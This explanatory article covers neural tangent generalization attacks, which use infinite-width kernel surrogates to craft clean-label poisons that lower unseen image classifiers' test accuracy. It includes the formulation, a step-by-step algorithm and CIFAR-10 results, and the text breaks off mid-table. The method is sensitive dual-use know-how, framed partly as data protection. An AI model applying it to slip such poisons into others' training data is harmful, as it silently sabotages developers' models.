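# Neural tangent kernels as surrogates for poisoning unknown neural networks

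## Poisoning data for a network the attacker has not seen

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data to damage a machine-learning system that learns from it. Here, the system is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples match the labels people gave those examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore influence the weights without modifying the network directly. Often the attacker does not know which network somebody else will train, so they have to design the changes using a stand-in. Since 2021, some researchers have used the neural tangent kernel as the stand-in. It describes extremely wide networks, whose predictions after training can be calculated with a formula.

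Much of this work is motivated by a defensive use, in which someone wants to publish images that people can still look at but that no network can usefully train on. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, had in mind owners such as online healthcare or music streaming services, which may not want their data used to train a mass surveillance model or a music generator. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, classify the method as both data protection and an attack. The mathematics is the same whoever has the right to the data, but an outsider who slips the same altered images into a hospital's training set commits sabotage. In both cases, "attacker" will mean the person who designs the change, and "victim" the network that someone else trains on the result. An owner can alter every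 image before publishing it, as Yuan and Wu assume by default, whereas a saboteur usually controls only a fraction of the training set, and the victim can learn from the rest.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A generalization attack changes training data to lower the victim model's accuracy on new, unaltered test data. Security researchers also call it an availability attack, and the poisoned data is often called unlearnable data. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, a victim may reach high accuracy on the poisoned training set and still give wrong answers on unaltered images, so the developer cannot detect the attack from training accuracy alone. An integrity attack instead makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker chooses. The common example is a backdoor, which makes the model err only when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Both kinds of poisoning happen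 before or during training, unlike the better-known adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs slightly and leaves the labels unchanged. This is harder than altering both, because the loss (a measure of how wrong a model's outputs are) depends on inputs and labels together, and the attacker can change only the inputs. An owner who poisons their own data has little choice but to keep the labels correct, because legitimate users need them.

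The attacker also needs the images to stay recognizable, and so works within a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Yuan and Wu set ε at 8/255, so each colour value may shift by at most 8 of its 255 steps. For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger change of 0.3, almost a third of the way from black to white.

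The attacker's knowledge of the victim matters just as much. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the victim's weights. Yuan and Wu use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) but not its weights, and "black-box" for one who knows neither. An attacker without access to the victim designs the poison against another model, the surrogate, and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also harms the victim.

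"Black-box" has no single agreed meaning in this literature. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, apply it to an attacker who has neither the model nor the training data, cannot query the system, and has to gather similar data to train a surrogate. A data owner holds the images that the victim will learn from and lacks only the model. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, classify this situation as limited knowledge with a surrogate learner. Yuan and Wu use "black-box" in this milder sense when they claim the first clean-label, black-box generalization attack on deep networks.

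### The bilevel problem

The attacker's task has a compact statement. Let $X^n$ and $Y^n$ be the $n$ training inputs and their labels, and let $X^m$ and $Y^m$ be $m$ clean validation examples that the attacker holds back to measure the damage. Write $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$ for a network with weights θ and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for a set of perturbations $P$, one for each training input:

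$$\max_{P}\; L\big(f(X^m;\theta^*),\,Y^m\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(f(X^n+P;\theta),\,Y^n\big),$$

with every entry of $P$ between −ε and ε. The right-hand side is the victim's developer at work, choosing weights that fit the poisoned training set as well as possible. The left-hand side is the attacker, who wants those same weights to do as badly as possible on clean data. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because the outer optimization depends on the result of an inner one. In a dirty-label attack a second set of perturbations would alter $Y^n$. An attacker who controls only some of the examples has to leave the other rows of $P$ at zero.

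The natural way to attack such a problem is gradient ascent: compute how the validation loss responds to each pixel of each training image, nudge all the pixels in the harmful direction, cut back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. The trouble lies in the response. $P$ does not appear in the validation loss at all. It acts only through the trained weights, and so the chain rule gives

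$$\nabla_P L_{\text{val}}=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial P}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}.$$

The last factor is routine, since every deep-learning library computes gradients with respect to weights. The matrix $\partial\theta^*/\partial P$ is another thing altogether. Its entries tell the attacker how the finished weights would have come out had one pixel in one training image been slightly brighter. For a network, the finished weights are the end of a long sequence of updates, $\theta_{s+1}=\theta_s-\eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_s,P)$, where η is the learning rate, the size of each step. Differentiating one update gives

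$$\frac{\partial\theta_{s+1}}{\partial P}=\big(I-\eta\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\frac{\partial\theta_s}{\partial P}-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}.$$

A changed pixel thus affects each training step both directly and through all the steps before it. Each step also adds to the calculation a matrix of second derivatives with as many rows and columns as the network has weights. Training takes thousands of steps, and the attacker has to differentiate through all of them to get a single gradient, then change $P$ slightly and start again.

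Some learners offer a way out. Logistic regression, ridge regression and support vector machines are convex: their training loss has the shape of a bowl, so any point where the slope is zero is a global minimum. The attacker can then forget how training reached the bottom and use only the fact that it did. At the optimum $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*,P)=0$, and this must remain true when $P$ changes. Differentiating the condition leads to

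$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial P}=-\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},$$

provided that the inverse exists. One system of linear equations has replaced the training run. Before 2017, as Muñoz-González and colleagues recount, researchers had built essentially all their gradient-based poisoning attacks on optimality conditions of this kind.

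The trick does not suit deep networks, because their loss surfaces have many points of zero slope and the condition does not identify which one a training run will reach. Developers also tend to stop training early, at weights where the slope is not zero. Large networks also make the matrix hard to invert, since the time required grows with the cube of the number of weights and the memory with its square. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to poison a modest digit-reading network with more than 450,000 weights, for which the matrix would have about 200 billion entries. Their own method, back-gradient optimization, avoids the inversion. It stops training the surrogate early, after 60 to 200 steps in their experiments on smaller models, and then goes back through the updates in reverse order, recomputing the earlier weights instead of storing them. The computation grows in proportion to the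 number of steps. But the attacker still has to run a training process for every gradient, and has to know or guess which network to train.

Poisons are easy to compute against a convex surrogate, but Yuan and Wu reject using one to attack a deep network on the ground that earlier work showed such attacks not to transfer. The question was more open in 2021 than they suggest, given the two papers they cite, by Muñoz-González and colleagues and by Demontis and colleagues. On spam and malware detection, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisons designed against linear classifiers had a noticeable effect on a small neural network with ten hidden neurons, though a weaker one than on other linear classifiers. The failure came in a single proof-of-concept test on a digit-recognition network, in which they added 10 poison points to 1,000 training images of three digits. The points designed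 against logistic regression were "totally ineffective", but 10 points designed directly against the network also raised its error only slightly. About one percent of poisoned data was too little to have much effect with either surrogate, so the result has little bearing on an owner who perturbs every image. Demontis and colleagues report that simpler models typically make better surrogates, because their loss varies less and the attacker finds better optima on it. Yuan and Wu's own surrogate is also a convex learner, though an unusual one.

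### Kernels

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a score for how similar they are. Kernel regression uses such scores to predict labels. Suppose that the labels are +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. To classify a new image $x$, kernel regression compares it with every training image and takes a weighted vote of the training labels:

$$\hat f(x)=k(x,X^n)\,K^{-1}\,Y^n,\qquad K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j).$$

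Here $k(x,X^n)$ is the row of similarities between the new image and each training image, and $K$ is the table of similarities between every pair of training images. The product $k(x,X^n)K^{-1}$ is a row of weights, one per training label.

The inverse of $K$ prevents double counting. Suppose the training set contains one cat and one dog, with a similarity of 0.5 between them and of 1 between each image and itself. A new image has a similarity of 0.8 to the cat and 0.4 to the dog. Weighting the labels by similarity alone would give the dog's label half the weight of the cat's. But the new image's similarity to the dog is exactly what one would expect from its similarity to the cat and the cat's similarity to the dog, 0.8 × 0.5, so the formula gives the cat's label a weight of 0.8 and the dog's a weight of 0. The prediction is 0.8, which classifies the image as a cat with fairly high confidence.

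This learner is very convenient for a poisoner because its whole training process reduces to one line of algebra, which the attacker can differentiate with respect to any pixel. It also suits clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged. A small change to a training image changes its similarity to all the other images, and therefore the weights of the vote on every new image. The attacker still has to choose a kernel. Because the poison is meant for neural networks, the kernel must describe a neural network, which an arbitrary similarity score does not.

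### The kernel of a network

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that belongs to a network. The easiest route to it starts from a simplification. Let $\theta_0$ be the random weights that a network has before training. For weights close to these, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

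This is the network linearized around its initial weights. Its output is linear in the weights but usually not in the input $x$, because $x$ still passes through all the layers of the original network when the gradient is computed. The gradient has one number per weight, which measures how much the output for $x$ would change if that weight changed slightly. Training the linearized network amounts to linear regression with each image's gradient as its features.

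The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Two images score high if the same weights matter to both outputs in the same direction. The score has a concrete meaning for training. When a gradient step corrects the output for $x'$, it shifts the output for $x$ in proportion to $\Theta(x,x')$. Adding up these shifts over $N$ training examples, Jacot and colleagues obtain the motion of the network's output on any input whatever. For squared error and very small steps it is

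$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where $t$ is training time. Each training example pushes on the output for $x$ with a force equal to its current error times its similarity to $x$.

The equation is exact, but using it requires knowing the kernel $\Theta_t$ throughout training, because the gradients depend on the weights and the weights change. An attacker would therefore have to run the training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel before training stops varying with the random draw of the weights. It converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant during training. Intuitively, when each layer has a great many neurons, each neuron needs to change only slightly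 for the output to change a lot, so the gradients barely change. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity, though Jacot and colleagues think this assumption is convenient rather than strictly necessary.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, if the learning rate is below a certain threshold, a sufficiently wide network follows the path of its linearization in the weights. The distance between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. When they trained three-layer networks of finite width on 128 MNIST digits for about 131,000 steps, the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the width, faster than the bound requires. In the infinite-width limit, the network's prediction at the end of training on squared error, averaged over random initial weights, is kernel regression with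 the NTK. A similar formula gives the average prediction at any earlier training time.

The attacker's inner problem is therefore convex again. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) presents this as the basic idea of NTK theory, which avoids the non-convexity that makes networks hard to analyse. It also affects how to read the 2021 objection to convex surrogates. If an NTK poison transfers to deep networks where a poison made against logistic regression does not, convexity cannot be why the logistic regression poison fails, and the explanation must be the similarity score or some other difference between the attacks.

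### Two kernels and two kinds of training

The term NTK can refer to two different kernels. The infinite-width kernel is the fixed limit just described. It is defined for an architecture, and one can compute it layer by layer without drawing random weights. The empirical kernel is defined for one finite network at one set of weights, and one computes it from that network's gradients, before or after training. The infinite-width kernel is appealing for a black-box attacker because it doesn't require guessing the victim's initial weights, and Yuan and Wu built their attack on it. An empirical kernel taken after training reflects how the training data changed the network's gradients, which the infinite-width kernel leaves out.

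Whether that omission matters depends on how the victim trains. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for cases where a model stays close to its linearization throughout training. The weights move so little that the kernel remains almost constant. Their analysis attributes this more to the scale of the model's output than to its width. Almost any model can fit the data with a tiny change in its weights if its output is multiplied by a large factor and the scaled output starts near zero. Wide networks with the usual normalization train lazily, but for two-layer networks a different normalization gives an infinite-width limit that is not lazy.

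The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change with the data, and the empirical kernel changes with them. An early layer may come to respond to edges or fur because those help with the task. Chizat and colleagues generated data from three neurons and trained a two-layer network on it. With small initial weights, the network's neurons lined up with those three. With large initial weights, training was lazy, meaning the neurons barely moved. The network fitted the training examples just as well but did worse on new ones. They then pushed convolutional networks, the standard type for images, towards the lazy regime, and accuracy fell until it was no better than that of some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks.

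Lee and colleagues knew of this objection and answered it with measurements. They reported close agreement between real networks of practical size and their linearizations in a range of conditions, including for a wide residual network, a design used in practice. Both findings can hold, because a network may follow its linearization closely on one task, at one width and learning rate, and diverge widely from it on another. The size of the gap in practice has to be measured.

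The kernel formula exists because, in the infinite-width limit it describes, the network's way of comparing images never changes, so the network learns no features. An ordinary developer's network has finite width, and if it recognizes photographs well, it has probably learned features from the images that the attacker altered. This raises the question of whether data produced with the formula can harm such a network.

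## How the kernel formula replaces the training run

Yuan and Wu's attack depends on one formula for the predictions of an extremely wide network after any chosen amount of training. The formula follows in a few lines from the equation of motion for a network's outputs, because the kernel in that equation stays constant in the infinite-width limit. The rest of the attack is gradient ascent on the pixels.

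### Solving the equation of motion

Let $K_{nn}$ be the table of similarities between pairs of training images, and $K_{mn}$ the table of similarities between each validation image (one per row) and each training image (one per column). Write $u(t)$ for the network's outputs on the training images at time $t$. With a constant kernel and squared error, these outputs obey

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta K_{nn}\,(u-Y^n).$$

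Here the learning rate η also absorbs the factor of one over the number of examples. The error $u-Y^n$ shrinks at a rate proportional to the error itself. For a single training image that means exponential decay, and for $n$ images the solution looks the same, with a matrix in the exponent:

$$u(t)-Y^n=e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\,\big(u(0)-Y^n\big).$$

The exponential of a matrix $A$ is the sum $I+A+A^2/2+A^3/6+\dots$, which is a matrix of the same size.

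The initial outputs $u(0)$ depend on the randomly drawn initial weights. In the infinite-width limit, they follow a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Their mean is zero, so an attacker who averages over the initial weights the victim might draw can drop $u(0)$. The average output on the training images is then $(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t})Y^n$.

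Each correction on a training image also shifts the outputs on similar validation images. Adding up these shifts from time 0 to time $t$, Lee and colleagues obtain the average prediction

$$\bar f(X^m;t)=K_{mn}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\,\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\big)\,Y^n.$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training labels, $Y^n$. The bracket determines how much of those labels the network has fitted by time $t$. It is zero at the start and approaches the identity matrix as $t$ goes to infinity, because the exponential vanishes, leaving only kernel regression. The inverse of $K_{nn}$ prevents double counting among similar training images, as in ordinary kernel regression, and $K_{mn}$ carries the result over to the validation images. With ten classes, $Y^n$ has ten columns, and the same matrices multiply each of them because the kernel does not depend on the labels.

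The formula doesn't include the victim's weights, so the attacker no longer needs to know how the finished weights would respond to a changed pixel. Unlike in back-gradient optimization, 4,096 training steps take no more computation than one, because the training length $t$ is just a number in the exponent.

The formula assumes squared-error loss and continuous training. Lee and colleagues show that a very wide network follows its linearization for other losses too, but they get a closed form only for squared error. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which compares predicted class probabilities with the label, so the surrogate and the victim often use different losses. For separate steps of gradient descent, $(I-\eta K_{nn})^s$ replaces the exponential after $s$ steps, and the two nearly agree when the steps are small. The learning-rate threshold in Lee and colleagues'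 proof is $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

The formula describes the average prediction of many networks, but the victim is a single network. If the attacker measures damage by squared error, the average damage equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across networks. Yuan and Wu maximize only the error of the average prediction and leave out the variance, which also depends on the poisoned images.

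### What the network learns first

An eigenvector of $K_{nn}$ is a pattern of numbers, one per training image, that multiplication by $K_{nn}$ merely rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns, and during training each one develops independently of the others. By time $t$ the network has learned the fraction

$$1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. It learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and may hardly touch those with small ones before the developer stops.

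A network can learn some patterns much faster than others. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits, using a network 10,000 neurons wide to approximate the infinite-width kernel, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At these rates, a network would learn half of the first pattern in about 15 units of training time and half of the second in about 640. The first pattern is almost the same for every image, so it does little to distinguish one digit from another. Jacot and colleagues see this ordering as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

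*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same account for separate steps, each of which multiplies the squared size of the unlearned part of a pattern by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$. The paper's plots show that true labels align well with the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so training on them is fast. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues depend on the images, so even a clean-label attacker can change both.

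For a single new image $x$, write $k$ for its similarities to the training images and $v_i$ for the eigenvectors, each scaled to length one. The prediction becomes

$$\bar f(x;t)=\sum_i \frac{1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}}{\lambda_i}\,(k\cdot v_i)(v_i\cdot Y^n).$$

When $t$ is very small, the fraction is close to $\eta t$ for every pattern, and the prediction reduces to $\eta t\,K_{mn}Y^n$. This is a sum of the training labels, each weighted by its image's similarity to the test image, with no correction for double counting. The correction appears as training continues, first for the patterns with large eigenvalues. An attacker who picks a small $t$ is therefore attacking a cruder learner than a large $t$ would give, and the best poison against one may not be the best against the other.

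### A worked example

The cat (+1) and the dog (−1) from the explanation of kernels have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. Their similarities to a new picture of a cat are 0.8 and 0.4, respectively. Let $\eta t=2$.

The kernel matrix has two eigenvectors. One gives both images the same value and has eigenvalue 1.5, and the other gives them opposite values and has eigenvalue 0.5. The labels are opposite, so they lie entirely along the second eigenvector. By $\eta t=2$ the network has learned $1-e^{-0.5\times 2}=0.632$ of the labels, so its outputs on the two training images are +0.632 and −0.632. If both images had been cats, it would have learned 95 percent of the labels by then, because correcting the output on one image would have moved the other output toward its label instead of away from it. Treating training as continuous makes little difference here, since twenty separate steps with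 a learning rate of 0.1 give 0.642.

For the new picture, full training would give 0.8, so the prediction at this point is 0.8 × 0.632 = 0.506, which correctly labels it a cat. If the attacker perturbs the training images so that the new picture's similarities become 0.55 to the cat and 0.60 to the dog, and everything else stays the same, the prediction falls to −0.063 and the network misclassifies the cat as a dog. Its outputs on the training images are still +0.632 and −0.632, so the developer sees nothing wrong in the training results. More training would not help, because the prediction would move towards −0.1.

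Some variations on the example show which changes matter:

| Change to the training images | New picture's similarity to cat and dog | Cat–dog similarity | Training outputs | Prediction for the new cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.50 | ±0.632 | 0.506 |
| Cat perturbed | 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.50 | ±0.632 | 0.190 |
| Dog perturbed | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.50 | ±0.632 | 0.253 |
| Both perturbed | 0.55 and 0.60 | 0.50 | ±0.632 | −0.063 |
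| Cat and dog made less alike | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | ±0.798 | 0.399 |

Neither perturbation alone changes the predicted class, but the two together do. In the last row, the new image's similarities don't change, and only the similarity between the two training images falls. The network then fits the training images better but predicts the new one less well.

The example simplifies one thing. A real attacker changes pixels, not similarities, and so cannot leave "everything else" alone.

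### How the pixels enter the kernel

To differentiate the formula with respect to the pixels, the attacker needs the infinite-width kernel as an explicit function of two images. Jacot and colleagues give a recursion that builds it one layer at a time. For a fully connected network with $d$ input values, a nonlinearity σ (the function that each neuron applies to its input) and a constant β that sets the influence of the bias terms, the recursion first computes how the random outputs of each layer vary together before training:

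$$\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')=\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}+\beta^2,\qquad \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')\big]+\beta^2.$$

The pair $(z,z')$ is normally distributed, with variances and covariance taken from $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. The NTK then starts from $\Theta^{(1)}=\Sigma^{(1)}$ and grows by

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=\Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(z)\,\sigma'(z')\big]+\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x').$$

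The last term comes from training the top layer, and the product before it comes from training the layers below. For some nonlinearities, the expectations have exact formulas. Lee and colleagues give the resulting kernels for the two nonlinearities that Yuan and Wu use: ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and Erf, a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

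This kernel depends on the pixels only through inner products of whole images. Adding a perturbation $p$ to $x$ changes $x\cdot x'$ by $p\cdot x'$, so the attacker can make a picture of a cat more similar to pictures of dogs by adding a faint pattern that correlates with dogs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up. The kernel also doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so rearranging them in the same way in every image would leave all the similarities unchanged.

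Yuan and Wu use two such kernels as surrogates. GP-FNN (GP stands for Gaussian process) is the average prediction of infinitely wide networks with five fully connected layers and the Erf nonlinearity. GP-CNN is the same for networks with two convolutional layers, which slide five-by-five-pixel filters over the image, followed by three fully connected layers, with the ReLU nonlinearity throughout. Both assume that training uses squared error and plain gradient descent on the whole training set.

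GP-CNN has no pooling layers, although most networks for photographs have them. Pooling combines features from different positions in an image, so a kernel that includes it has to compare different positions in the two images as well as matching ones. Yuan and Wu left it out because of the extra computation. The perturbations from GP-CNN look much like those from the fully connected surrogate. Yuan and Wu suspect this is because infinitely wide convolutional networks without global average pooling behave much like fully connected ones.

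Yuan and Wu built their code on the software library presented in *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), so they did not have to program these kernels by hand. A user of the library specifies an architecture and then trains it either at finite width or, through the NTK, at infinite width.

### The attack, step by step

With the formula in place of the inner optimization, the bilevel problem has a single level. A hat marks a kernel matrix computed from poisoned training images, and Yuan and Wu look for

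$$\max_{P}\;L\big(\bar f(X^m;\hat K_{mn},\hat K_{nn},Y^n,t),\,Y^m\big),$$

within the same budget as before. They call the method the neural tangent generalization attack, or NTGA. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation $P$ within the budget and add it to the training images.
2. Compute both kernel matrices again. $\hat K_{nn}$ compares poisoned images with each other, and $\hat K_{mn}$ compares clean validation images with poisoned training images.
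3. Put the matrices into the formula to get the predictions at time $t$, and measure the loss on the validation labels.
4. Differentiate that loss with respect to every pixel of every training image, going back through the formula and the kernel.
5. Move each pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
6. Cut back any change that exceeds ε, and return to step 2.

By default, the attacker repeats this loop ten times. Step 5 uses only the sign of each derivative because the budget limits each pixel separately, so a small step raises the loss most when every pixel moves as far as it can. For CIFAR-10, Yuan and Wu set the step at 0.003, so ten steps add up to 0.03, just under the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). For MNIST, they use steps of 0.04 and a budget of 0.3, so a pixel that starts unchanged and keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit after eight steps. They also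 tested a faster version that uses the whole budget in one step.

The formula solves the inner problem exactly, but only for the surrogate. The outer problem is still not convex, so the attacker may end up with a perturbation that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

The main paper and its supplement differ on some experimental settings. According to the main paper, Yuan and Wu held back 15 percent of each training set for validation, which would be 7,500 images for CIFAR-10. The supplement gives 10,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 190 for a two-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

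### Why the attacker solves for all the images together

The derivative in step 4 is simplest for a fully trained surrogate, where the prediction is $\hat K_{mn}\hat K_{nn}^{-1}Y^n$. Let $a=\hat K_{nn}^{-1}Y^n$. A small change in the training images then changes the prediction by

$$d\bar f=(d\hat K_{mn})\,a-\hat K_{mn}\hat K_{nn}^{-1}\,(d\hat K_{nn})\,a.$$

The first term comes from changes in the similarity between training and validation images, like the shift from 0.8 to 0.55 in the example. The second comes from changes in the similarity among training images. Both contain $a$, which depends on every training image and label, so the best change to one image depends on all the others. Yuan and Wu call these changes collaborative perturbations. Each is too small to notice, but their effects add up in the predictions.

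The Return Favor Attack, an earlier method used for comparison, also aims to spoil accuracy. It first trains a surrogate network, then retrains the last layer so that the network does badly on validation data. It then perturbs each training image to suit those weights. Because the weights stay fixed during this step, the perturbation of one image doesn't depend on the other images or how many there are.

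How strongly the training images interact in NTGA depends on $t$. For very small $t$, the prediction is roughly $\eta t\,\hat K_{mn}Y^n$, which doesn't contain $\hat K_{nn}$, so the similarities among the training images hardly matter. The images still influence each other because the loss depends on the sum of their contributions to the prediction.

### The cost of the matrices, and blocks

The kernel matrix $K_{nn}$ has one row and one column per training image. Its size doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the network can be infinitely wide, but a large dataset is a problem. With 50,000 images, $K_{nn}$ has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert it or compute its exponential grows roughly with the cube of the number of images. The attacker must also differentiate through both operations, and repeat all of this in every round because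 the images have changed.

Yuan and Wu address this with a blockwise version, B-NTGA, which divides the training images into groups of $b$ and solves the problem for each group as if the victim would train on nothing else. This keeps only the square blocks along the diagonal of $K_{nn}$ and discards the similarities between images in different groups. With 50,000 images and blocks of 4,000, the attacker keeps 8 percent of the entries, and the cubic part of the computation falls by a factor of about 150. Several machines can also process different blocks in parallel.

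With the data split into blocks, the attacker can no longer adjust an image's perturbation to those in other blocks, even though the victim will train on all the blocks at once. In the extreme case of $b=1$, the surrogate learns from a single image with a single label. Larger blocks gave stronger poisons in every comparison that Yuan and Wu ran. They used blocks of 5,000 for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10. For the ImageNet subset, the main paper gives 1,000 and the supplement 2,220. This difference matters because the subset has only 2,600 training images, so a block of 2,220 would contain about 85% of them.

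Even with blocks, NTGA is slow compared with later attacks. Yuan and Wu report about five hours for CIFAR-10. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a similar measurement of 5.2 hours, versus about half an hour for error-maximizing noise, which an attacker computes using one trained network with fixed weights. They consider NTGA's running time an obstacle to poisoning large datasets.

### Choosing the training time

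The attacker still has to choose $t$, the point in training at which the formula predicts the victim's answers. Yuan and Wu tried 1, 8, 64, 512, 4,096 and infinity. The formula depends on $t$ only through the product $\eta t$, so these values are measured in steps at the surrogate's learning rate. They do not translate directly into steps or passes through the data for a victim with a different learning rate. A real network may also learn faster than the formula predicts. Jacot and colleagues noticed that narrower networks seemed to learn faster than wider ones, possibly because their kernels grow during training, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

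The main reason to avoid a large $t$ is that developers stop training early, usually when accuracy on held-back data no longer improves. A poison designed for infinite training may do its damage through patterns that the victim has not learned by then. On CIFAR-10, the poison for infinite $t$ was the most harmful to GP-FNN, but only after a million steps, and Yuan and Wu point out that nobody trains for that long. If $t$ is too small, the surrogate has learned so little that it no longer represents a trained network. When the victim was a second kernel model, poisons with a small $t$ worked better if it stopped early, and those with a large $t$ worked better if it trained for longer.

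A small $t$ also makes the poison's perturbations smooth and simple, while a large $t$ makes them finer-grained. Yuan and Wu connect this with earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. The eigenvalues suggest a similar but incomplete explanation. For some common kernels, small eigenvalues belong to functions that vary rapidly from one input to another, but rapid variation between images is not the same as fine texture within an image.

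To set $t$ without access to the victim, Yuan and Wu suggest that the attacker run the surrogate on each candidate poison, note where its test accuracy peaks, and pick the poison with the lowest peak. For CIFAR-10, GP-FNN's stopping points agreed well with those of a finite network of the same design, which is good evidence that the method works for a gray-box attacker. In the black-box case, the best $t$ varied with the victim. Smaller values tended to work better against convolutional networks and larger ones against fully connected networks. Yuan and Wu think this may be because convolutional networks need fewer examples to learn from images. The CIFAR-10 dataset they released as "best" uses $t=4096$ with GP-FNN and $t=8$ with GP-CNN, but they chose these values using experimental results that an attacker who has never seen the victim would not have.

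## What the poisons did to finite networks

Yuan and Wu trained ordinary finite networks on their poisoned images and measured how well those networks classified clean ones. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network's accuracy fell from 92% when trained on clean images to 33% when trained on poisoned ones. The damage depended heavily on the training time $t$ for which the attacker designed the poison, and on how many images the attacker perturbed together.

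### Victims and training conditions

Yuan and Wu ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the two-class subset of ImageNet, which contains bulbuls (a family of songbirds) and jellyfish. They perturbed every training image but left the labels unchanged. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. Each accuracy they report is an average over five runs.

The experiments used five victim networks. Two are finite networks with the same layers as the surrogates: a fully connected network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, and a convolutional network with 64 filters in each of its two convolutional layers. An attacker who uses the matching kernel against one of these has gray-box knowledge. The third victim is the fully connected network with ReLU in place of Erf. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, are standard designs for photographs, with 18 and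 121 layers. ResNet18 has residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. Both networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread across the current batch of images.

Every victim network violated the assumptions behind the kernel formula, since each had finite width and trained on small random batches of images. According to Yuan and Wu's supplement, the convolutional network and the ReLU network used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and the others used stochastic gradient descent. The ReLU network, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 minimized cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 trained for 200 passes through the data, with a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.1 to zero. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 also used random flips and crops as data augmentation, so they rarely trained on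 an image exactly as the attacker had left it.

Two earlier attacks served as baselines. *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise* (Chan-Hon-Tong, 2018) introduced the Return Favor Attack (RFA). *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations. Yuan and Wu gave both attacks finite surrogates with the same layers as the kernel surrogates. In the gray-box tests this favours the baselines, because their surrogate has exactly the victim's architecture and size.

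### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives each victim's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in percent. RFA and DeepConfuse use the convolutional surrogate. For the kernel attacks, the number in parentheses is the $t$ that lowered that victim's accuracy the most.

| Victim | Clean training data | RFA | DeepConfuse | GP-CNN, best t | GP-CNN, t = 1 | GP-FNN, best t | GP-FNN, t = 1 |
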